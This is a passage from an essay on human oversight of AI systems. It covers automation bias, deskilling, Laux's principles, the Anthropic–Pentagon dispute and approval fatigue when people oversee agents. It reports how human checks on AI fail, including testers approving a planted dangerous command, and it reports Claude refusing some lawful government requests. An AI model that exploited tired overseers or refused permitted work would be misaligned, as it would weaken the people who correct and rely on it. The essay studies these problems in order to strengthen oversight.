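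The elected council is the best candidate to choose the measure. The supplier shouldn't choose, because it does not answer to the claimants, and neither should the officer, since she sees one file at a time and her colleague might choose differently. The council should hear from both groups first and publish its reasons. Even then, a majority on the council could pick the measure that suits its own voters, so claimants need a court that can enforce discrimination law. That law may also rule out some options, such as a separate cut-off for each group.

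Laux observes that people may find it easier to agree on a benchmark for safety than for fairness, and warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty about values. A supplier's report that the software "passed its fairness test" would create this illusion if it omitted that the software would have failed a different fairness test.

### How much policy an officer may make

It is hard for the officer to leave politics to the council and just apply its rules. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have too many cases and too little time, and their rules don't fit every case, so they develop routines to cope. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy that the public experiences. For example, if the council excuses claimants who miss interviews "for good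 cause", but the officer never has time to telephone anyone, then in practice only claimants who write to explain their absence are excused.

In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who worked in an American anti-poverty agency for his research, describes how officials have to be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful, though these aims often conflict. Under pressure, officials tend to drift into a single narrow attitude, such as indifference, a focus on catching cheats, or devotion to the people in front of them. An officer who decides to "just follow the software" does not avoid this, because she adopts the attitude of whoever set it up.

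The objection to the officer making political judgements is that nobody elected her. Suppose the council voted for the rule on missed interviews after a public debate. The officer thinks the rule is cruel and cancels every suspension under it. She has repealed the rule for her own claimants, while people in the next district still lose their money. A colleague who thinks benefits are too generous could use the same power to reject every excuse, and if she would not want him to have that power, she should not claim it herself.

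This is a good objection when the public made the rule. It is much weaker when the supplier chose the cut-off, or when a manager told the software to save as much as possible and informed nobody. The officer has no public mandate to replace these choices with her own, but the people who made them had no mandate either, so she does not owe them the deference she owes a council vote. She also has good reason to make sure the council finds out.

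This leaves the overseer a fair amount of discretion. She can use her practical wisdom to decide what a public rule means for a particular claimant. Each time she does, she makes policy in a small way. She should not use individual cases to defeat the rule's purpose. If she objects to the purpose itself, she needs another way to act on her objection.

### Escalation, recorded dissent and refusal

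The mildest option is escalation, in which the overseer takes the problem to someone with the authority to solve it. Suppose a third of all claimants have a legal adviser, but only six of the 240 people whom the software flagged last month for incomplete files have one. If advisers made no difference, about 80 would. This gap is enough to justify an investigation, although it does not prove that the software selects people who are unlikely to appeal, since advisers may also help their clients complete their forms. Reporting these figures is much more useful than complaining that the system feels unfair.

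Escalation fails if the overseer can write only to the manager who chose the savings target. The office should therefore give her a second route, perhaps to the council's auditor, and set a deadline for a reply.

Meanwhile she has files to decide. When she confirms a suspension, she can record her dissent by noting in the file that the regulations permit it but that she considers the selection unfair. If the claimant can read the note, it may help them appeal. It also prevents the office from claiming later that nobody had noticed. But the note does not restore the money claimants need for rent, and an officer who writes the same note on 200 files may start to feel that she has done her part.

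Finally, she can refuse to confirm the suspensions at all. This is a serious step for a public official, and it is justified only if the wrong is grave and the other routes have failed or would take too long. She should refuse openly, by returning the files and explaining why.

If an officer openly refuses to process the suspensions, her manager could give the files to someone more compliant the same afternoon, whereas quietly cancelling them might protect people for months. But if she acts in secret, nobody can correct her when she is mistaken, and the council never learns that its software has a bad objective. Secrecy might be defensible where open refusal would expose people to violence, but it is much harder to defend where claimants can appeal. The office could reduce the conflict between acting openly and protecting claimants by agreeing in advance to continue payments while someone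 independent considers the officer's objection.

### Laux's six principles

An officer with these powers could misuse them. Laux's solution is to design her role on the assumption that she may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who calls it the "paradox of democracy". People can trust democratic institutions partly because those institutions have distrust built into them, through elections, courts and limited terms of office. Laux derives six principles from this, which might look like this in the benefits office:

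| Principle | In the benefits office | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office shows with evidence that its overseers can do the job | Evidence about fairness depends on a disputed standard |
| Periodical mandates | A new outside auditor takes over every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide the hardest cases | Groups can reinforce their members' mistakes |
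| Limited competence of institutions | No single body sets the rules, applies them and reviews the results | A less expert body may restrain a more expert one |
| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal and go to court | They need to know what went wrong |
| Transparency | The office publishes how it oversees the software and how well this works | Published information may be too technical for the public |

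"Competence" in the fourth principle means legal powers rather than ability. Laux applies this principle and periodical mandates only to second-degree overseers, such as auditors.

Collective decisions can guard against both bad motives and poor judgement. If three officers are each right about 80% of difficult files and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But a majority vote won't correct a prejudice they all share, such as one against people who sound nervous. The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux suggests adding a third if the aim is better judgement, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their views. At half an hour per file, three officers each reviewing the same 80 files a week would need 120 hours in total, compared with 40 for one officer.

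Laux expects his principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against lack of ability, and he accepts that the principles conflict with one another. For example, an auditor who is replaced every three years is harder for the supplier to win over but knows less about the software. Someone has to decide how to balance independence against knowledge, which is another value judgement.

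The principles restrain the officer who checks the decisions, but whoever chose the cut-off may need more restraint. The office could apply the same principles to that choice. For example, the cut-off could expire after a year unless the council reviews the latest figures for each group and votes to renew it.

### The people around the loop

Laux keeps overseers honest by separating them from others, whereas Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks good oversight depends on bringing people together. She argues that its quality depends more on the relationships among humans than on the relationship between a system and its designated human, which lawmakers tend to concentrate on. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing comes from interactions with other people. On this view, an officer can't simply learn to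 oversee on a training course and then do it alone.

Banks discusses the relationships that overseers have with one another, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect. Software may weaken relationships between overseers by making advice from colleagues seem unnecessary. An officer who would once have asked a colleague about an odd claim may not do so after seeing a precise score. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. The study concerned chatbots, so it applies to software that flags claims only if the officer also asks a chatbot for advice. Still, someone who gets used to agreement may find a critical colleague harder to tolerate.

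Developers and overseers each know things that the other needs. The officer knows that one payroll company's records are always a week late, and the developer knows how much weight the software gives them. If they never talk, the officer will keep correcting the same error because the developer won't know to fix it.

Claimants and their advisers may know more than the officers or the developer about how the system affects people. An adviser who sees 30 suspended tenants in a month might notice that all of them are afraid of officials. Officers, the developer and a few claimants' advisers could share what they know at a monthly meeting. Advisers only meet people who seek help, so the office would have to find some of the people who don't.

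Banks's article is a short opinion piece and does not test whether better relationships lead to fewer wrong decisions. Close relationships also carry the risk that worries Laux, because an officer who likes the developer may be slow to report that the software is failing. The benefits office could use both ideas by having officers who work closely with the developer and claimants, and an auditor who does not.

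### The dispute over human control of weapons

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, clashed over who decides how much human judgement is enough. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Negotiations failed, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which allowed it to bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it.

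The government's argument resembles the objection to the officer who repeals a rule she dislikes. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to use force, within laws that Congress passes and courts apply. Nobody elected Anthropic, which also has commercial interests and could change its terms later. If every supplier added its own conditions, contractors would be making military policy.

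There is also a practical argument. PJ Media's opinion article *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, so commanders could not be sure that it would perform a lawful task when they needed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a similar point in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, which is broader than the two exclusions described in other accounts. He argued that because the department's suppliers develop weapons, software they cannot use for that work is a risk to the supply chain.

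Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. A manufacturer may know its product's weaknesses better than a customer. Anthropic also stated its limits openly, and the government could buy from someone else. In a court filing that MeriTalk describes, 17 former national security officials supported the company, warning that developers would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation.

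The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She also thought the military should have wide latitude to choose which companies it works with, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

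In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the law concerns what a company does, not why, though it did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block authorised work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

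The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved the problem of refused requests, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely in late November.

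The dispute involves three powers that are better considered separately. A company can decline to sell its product for a use it thinks is dangerous, much as the officer can openly refuse to confirm a suspension. The government can then buy from another company. Neither choice prevents the other side from acting on its own judgement. It is harder to decide whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the product in their defence work. The government has an interest in knowing that every part of a military system will function, but a broad power to exclude companies could make suppliers afraid to state their limits.

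A company can sometimes restrict the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and still work with the Pentagon. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two companies' terms may differ in ways that matter to the Pentagon. OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions but not "make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

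Legislation would have an advantage over both the Pentagon's position and the company's. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon chooses how much human judgement to require wherever Congress has set no rule. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the department decides what is appropriate. A company's contract binds only its own customers, and the public has no vote on it.

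Neither court had to decide how much human judgement is enough, and a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons does not settle it either. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, points out that AI can shorten the process leading to a strike from hours to minutes or seconds. An operator with ten seconds for each target could approve 360 an hour. The weapon would not be fully autonomous, but she would have even less time than an officer with 2.4 minutes for each benefit claim. A useful law would therefore have to specify what the operator must know about a target, how long she must have to consider it, and whether the weapon fires if she does nothing.

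## Keeping the overseer attentive and skilled

A law can give a weapons operator enough time to consider each target, but can't ensure that she uses it well. After the machine has chosen a few hundred targets correctly, she may stop looking closely, and after a few years she may lose the ability to choose targets without it. The benefits officer faces the same two risks, even if she is conscientious.

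### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about the people who run automated industrial plants and fly automated aircraft. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

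Taking over requires skill, and automation has removed the practice that maintains it. When an experienced operator changes a plant's output, she makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent some years only watching the machine may perform like a beginner. Her knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. She also needs to know what the plant is doing when she takes over. Operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was running.

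People usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, but lack of practice has left her with less. Suppose the benefits officer has reviewed only the software's flags for three years. Then a payroll company changes its file format, the software breaks down, and she has to work out hundreds of claims from scratch, including those the new format has scrambled.

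Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next operators would lack those skills. The Allegheny County hotline workers had likewise learned the job before the risk tool arrived. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for such experience because these skills develop through use and feedback. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training, and an office that bought software to save on staff has probably not budgeted for it.

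### Watching for rare errors

Simply watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

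The half-hour limit fits an officer who watches a screen in case something goes wrong. An officer who opens a new file every half hour has more to do, but she may stop expecting errors if they are rare. If 20 of the week's 80 flags are wrong, she sees about four errors a day, but if only one is wrong, she could read carefully from Monday to Thursday without finding it.

An overseer who misses rare errors may still be attentive, since a strict threshold for overriding can be the best policy when the software is very accurate. She fails when she stops looking at the evidence at all, because she will then miss even obvious errors, such as a wrong date of birth in a payroll record.

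### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, the overseer fails to act because the machine did not alert her. For example, she does not notice that a claimant has moved abroad because the software left the claim in payment. In an *error of commission*, she follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. For example, she suspends a man's payments because of another man's wages, even though her screen shows two different dates of birth. She can prevent errors of commission by reading the flagged files carefully, but to prevent errors of omission she has to look at files that the software never sent her.

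*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how prone people can be to errors of commission. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

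| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was simulated, so the figures do not measure how often radiologists make mistakes with a real one.

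### Why better software makes this harder

Some researchers call the overseer's growing complacency the *control problem*. As a machine becomes more reliable, the overseer gets less practice, has fewer events to keep her alert, and sees errors less often. She also has better grounds for deferring to it, which makes automation bias hard to resist. A plainly bad machine causes less trouble of this kind because people keep checking it. With an almost perfect one, their lapses do little harm. The danger is greatest in between, as an invented example for the benefits office shows:

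| Software | Wrong flags among 80 | Share the officer catches | Wrong suspensions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| Good | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Almost perfect | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Nobody knows how steeply this officer's attention would fall. If it fell as assumed here, replacing the poor software with the good software would harm two more households a week, even though the supplier could truthfully report that it had halved the software's errors.

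Dividing the work differently is a better way to keep the officer attentive than keeping bad software. The office could give the software narrow tasks that it performs almost perfectly, such as adding up verified payslips, and leave the officer whole decisions to make herself, so that she has more to do and less to monitor.

### Doctors and a failing AI

A system that works well can also start to malfunction while someone is relying on it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors still working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors.

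Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. But they had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the third ten, and none for the last ten. For those last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

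With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the first ten sounds correctly, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Their accuracy had fallen to 58% by the last ten. In the second, third and fourth blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging the sounds without it. Participants using the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and unaided people in any block.

Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so. Anyone who had realised that the last ten recommendations were all wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite each time.

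Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing* and expected it to help people resist bad advice. It did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten sounds, participants who judged first got 52% right, and those who saw the recommendation first got 65%. With only 24 people in each group, this difference may not recur, but the trial does not support cognitive forcing.

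As the AI got worse, the people who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers stayed about as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. If so, a supplier's accuracy figure can keep undermining overseers' confidence long after the AI no longer meets it.

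The experiment was artificial. The decline was fast and always came in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The procedure described in the paper also gave them no feedback on their answers, so they could detect the fault only from their own disagreements with the AI. The Allegheny hotline workers, who had other evidence to check, handled faulty scores better. An office that wants its officer to notice a malfunction should give her evidence that did not come through the software.

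Detecting a malfunction should not depend on the officer noticing it, however. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect one than a busy doctor, because they can track results across many patients. In the benefits office, a simple chart would show that flags from one payroll company had risen from 16 a week to 50. The officer could read all 50 files without realising they had anything in common.

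### Whether regular use of AI erodes skill

Some of the most direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. AI systems can mark possible polyps on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using such a system in some examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

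According to a media release on Scimex, a science news site, the team stressed the limits of its observational study. The doctors may have seen different patients after the AI arrived, or chosen different patients to examine without it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

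| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while the AI was on, but they learned nothing lasting from it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after the AI phase as before it. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

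This result does not rule out a loss of skill. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, and the inexperienced doctors were still learning. Their examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about two years after they had joined the study, so ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different growths.

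The studies also tested doctors under different conditions. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested them after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained nothing from the AI, had never relied on it much, so stopping had little effect on their performance.

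Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection rates without AI held up after AI was introduced. A comment on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period.

The Polish study's question, how well people work without AI after using it regularly, is the more relevant one for an overseer. If the benefits software fails after months of daily use, the officer has to do its work that same day and cannot wait for her skill to return. She may also have lost more skill than the doctors in the study, who still steered the camera and searched the bowel themselves when the AI was on.

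### Remedies for the single file

Judging a case before seeing the machine's output failed in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues think it could help preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take extra time. People also do not always abandon their first view. The Douglas County child welfare teams discussed each report before seeing its score, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. A first judgement may help an overseer resist bad advice only if she is confident in it, and that confidence may also lead her to reject good advice.

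The officer at the benefits office receives only flagged files, so she knows the software's verdict on each one before she opens it. To let her judge independently, the office would have to mix in files the software had not flagged and hide which were which. Adding 20 of these to the week's 80 would cut her time per file from 30 minutes to 24.

So far, explanations have done little to protect people from bad machine advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians used a systematically biased AI model. They were 61.7% accurate when they saw only its predictions and 63.9% accurate when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the earlier experiment on antidepressants, a simple explanation made wrong recommendations more harmful. Explanations may work better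 when they lead the officer to a record she can check, but these results are a reason to test that before relying on it.

Showing the officer which flags the software is unsure about might help her decide where to look. Schlicker and colleagues recommend this, but their trial did not test it. Suppose the software marks 20 of the 80 flags as uncertain. She could spend an hour on each of those and 20 minutes on each of the other 60, which would fill her 40-hour week. This works if the errors are concentrated in the uncertain files. But software that has matched a name perfectly may report complete certainty even when the wages belong to another man with the same name, and a display of "99% certain" would encourage her to skip the one check that could expose the mistake.

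The office could also plant errors by adding files with flags it knows to be wrong, so that the officer has something to find in a quiet week. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator will then stop trusting it. This objection is based on argument rather than a trial, and the office could partly address it by telling the officer in advance that some files are tests and revealing each one after she has decided it. No claimant's payment should depend on a test file. Four test files a week would take two hours and would also help the office measure the officer's hit rate. However, she might learn to recognise the tests, or become good at finding only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

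### Remedies for the working week

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that heavy use of AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. They focus mainly on AI agents, whose users can develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading the requests they approve. They want organisations to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and protect their professional skills. This is a position paper, so it argues for these measures but does not test them.

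Rotation makes most sense for someone who watches a screen, given the half-hour limit on attention. But Bainbridge also observed that a new operator needs 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, so if operators changed every half hour, nobody would have that feel for long. Two people could overlap, but both would have to be paid. The benefits officer has an easier option. Her files can wait, so she could alternate between reviewing flags, telephoning claimants and deciding claims of her own.

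Workload limits address a different cause, which is that people with several tasks tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling. In an editorial on the Jabbour experiment, which AuntMinnieEurope quotes, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to compound the errors that automation bias causes. Checking the machine also adds work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. The office might cap the officer at 16 flagged files a day and continue payments on the rest until she reaches them. But a cap doesn't help an officer who is bored, and lowering it far enough would leave her with too little to do.

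The remaining remedy is for operators to practise without the machine. Bainbridge suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or using simulators if that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so she suggests training operators in general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

The colonoscopy studies only partly support this idea. The Norwegian doctors showed no measurable loss after they returned to working unaided. But the Polish doctors had kept doing some examinations without AI, and their results fell anyway. If that fall was a real loss of skill, a little unaided work is not enough to prevent it.

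The practice may need to be more deliberate. Each week the officer could decide four claims without the software and compare her answers with a colleague's on the same claims. At half an hour per claim, this would take two hours, or 5% of her week. The comparison matters because people can repeat a mistake for years if nobody points it out. New officers have no earlier skill to maintain, so they would need far more practice, perhaps several months of deciding claims before they see a flag.

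### Designing the job

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual control. She thought a monitoring job that requires no skill was among the worst kinds of job, because it is very boring but carries great responsibility. An overseer in such a job may stop paying attention even if the office has provided every safeguard.

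In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people with grading experience, asking them to oversee an AI system and then say how they would redesign the oversight. Half were computer science students and half were psychology researchers. Each had 20 minutes to check the system's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

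Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this slow and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One psychologist explained that the layout of the answers had made her group's task look like ordinary grading, so they graded as they usually did. Participants later preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, or those of students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for students the AI had unfairly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the others in the group. Another looked for marks to deduct, and felt bad about it.

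The participants wanted to know what their role was, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. When they drew interfaces on paper, all four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and one participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Some groups added reminders to take a break or stop. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other tutors, which would give people a reason to keep reading closely.

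Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each answer so that they would not slip back into grading everything. This may suit a tutor, but in the benefits office suspensions would go through without the officer's approval unless she stopped them. The sensible version would remove the button only for the 920 claims left in payment, where she could look for patterns without having to approve each one.

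Two groups also wanted to give the AI a human or animal character and talk to it as a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias and over-reliance. An officer may find it harder to overrule such a character than a list of flags.

In the workshops, 12 people described what they disliked about 20 minutes of oversight, but Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new designs would help anyone find more errors. They connect the results to an established model of good work, in which a job should be stimulating, let people master it, give them some autonomy, connect them with others, and make tolerable demands. These aims can conflict. Showing the officer how each suspension affects a family would give her work more meaning, but it could also make 80 files a week unbearable. If she can choose which files to read, she may pick the interesting ones over dull ones that matter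 just as much to the claimants. Some participants similarly picked the answers that were most fun to check.

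## Overseeing agents that act in many steps

When the software sends the officer a flagged file, she has a single decision to check. She has far more to watch when she oversees an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human direction between them. Anthropic describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs a person's input.

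Suppose a payroll company has sent the benefits office a month of faulty wage records. The officer asks an agent to find and correct every claim the errors affected. The agent searches the files, writes a small program to compare wages with earlier months, emails employers, corrects records, restarts payments and writes to claimants. This might take 1,000 actions.

The harm may now come from a step in the middle that leaves no trace in the finished work, such as an email that tells an employer one of his staff is on benefits. The officer is also the agent's user. She wants the job done by Friday, and every action she stops to question delays it. She may also lack the knowledge to check parts of the task. She understands benefits law, but she can't read the program that compares the wages.

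### Small errors and long logs

If an agent is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

A real agent may do better than this, because it can notice that a step has failed and try again, and many errors do no harm. But errors may also be connected. If, at the third step, the agent misunderstands which claims count as affected, the next 97 steps may all follow correctly from that misunderstanding, and an officer who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

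The supervisor would not have time to check all 1,000 actions anyway. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take eight hours and 20 minutes, which is more than a working day, and 30 seconds is not long enough to judge a program.

### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now design agents makes this worse. The user has to pursue her own goal, approve actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee where the plan is heading. The information she needs is long and technical, and it arrives faster than she can read it, so she takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed automated tests. Overseeing the agent then makes her an even weaker check, because she tires of approving actions and gradually loses skill.

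Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems, and a tired user's approval looks the same in the data as a careful user's. Training could therefore favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but do not show that it has happened.

They want developers to build in pauses before important actions. Before the agent emails 60 employers, it might ask the officer what assumption her approval depends on. They also want developers to group related actions so that she can review them together, and to use ordinary programs for checks that need no judgement.

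Organisations that use agents should schedule breaks, share long tasks between several people and drop targets that reward output over scrutiny. They could also look for signs that review has become automatic, such as approvals that take no longer for more complicated actions. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for other purposes. The monitoring is also easy to defeat, because an officer who knows she is being timed can wait a few seconds before she clicks.

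Another proposal is that the overseer should not gain from the agent's work being approved. This is hard to reconcile with the usual arrangement, in which users approve work they requested themselves. The benefits office could follow the proposal for a few serious actions by having a colleague of the user approve them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan while the agent carries it out. Another is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but a tired user is still unlikely to read a better log.

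### How often users approve and interrupt

Independent evidence is scarce. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real users' sessions with coding agents, calls existing knowledge of how users and agents interact "largely anecdotal". The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its coding agent. The company profits when people let its agents run for longer, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

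According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the single actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The decline is what approval fatigue would produce, although the testers had no work of their own at risk and people may be more careful with their own files.

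People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one human message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

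This is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they caught an error. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. Anthropic also looked at other companies' agents built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

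The testers' decline supports what Mitchell and colleagues say about fatigue within a session. The rise in interruptions suggests that people do adapt over months, at least in software, where they can run a program to see whether it works. Neither result shows whether users lose skill.

Poor information adds to the fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do to their files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may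 come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product should not treat it as a sign of growing trust.

### Choosing what to review

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much an agent does alone is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of its abilities. The benefits office can therefore choose where to direct the officer's attention.

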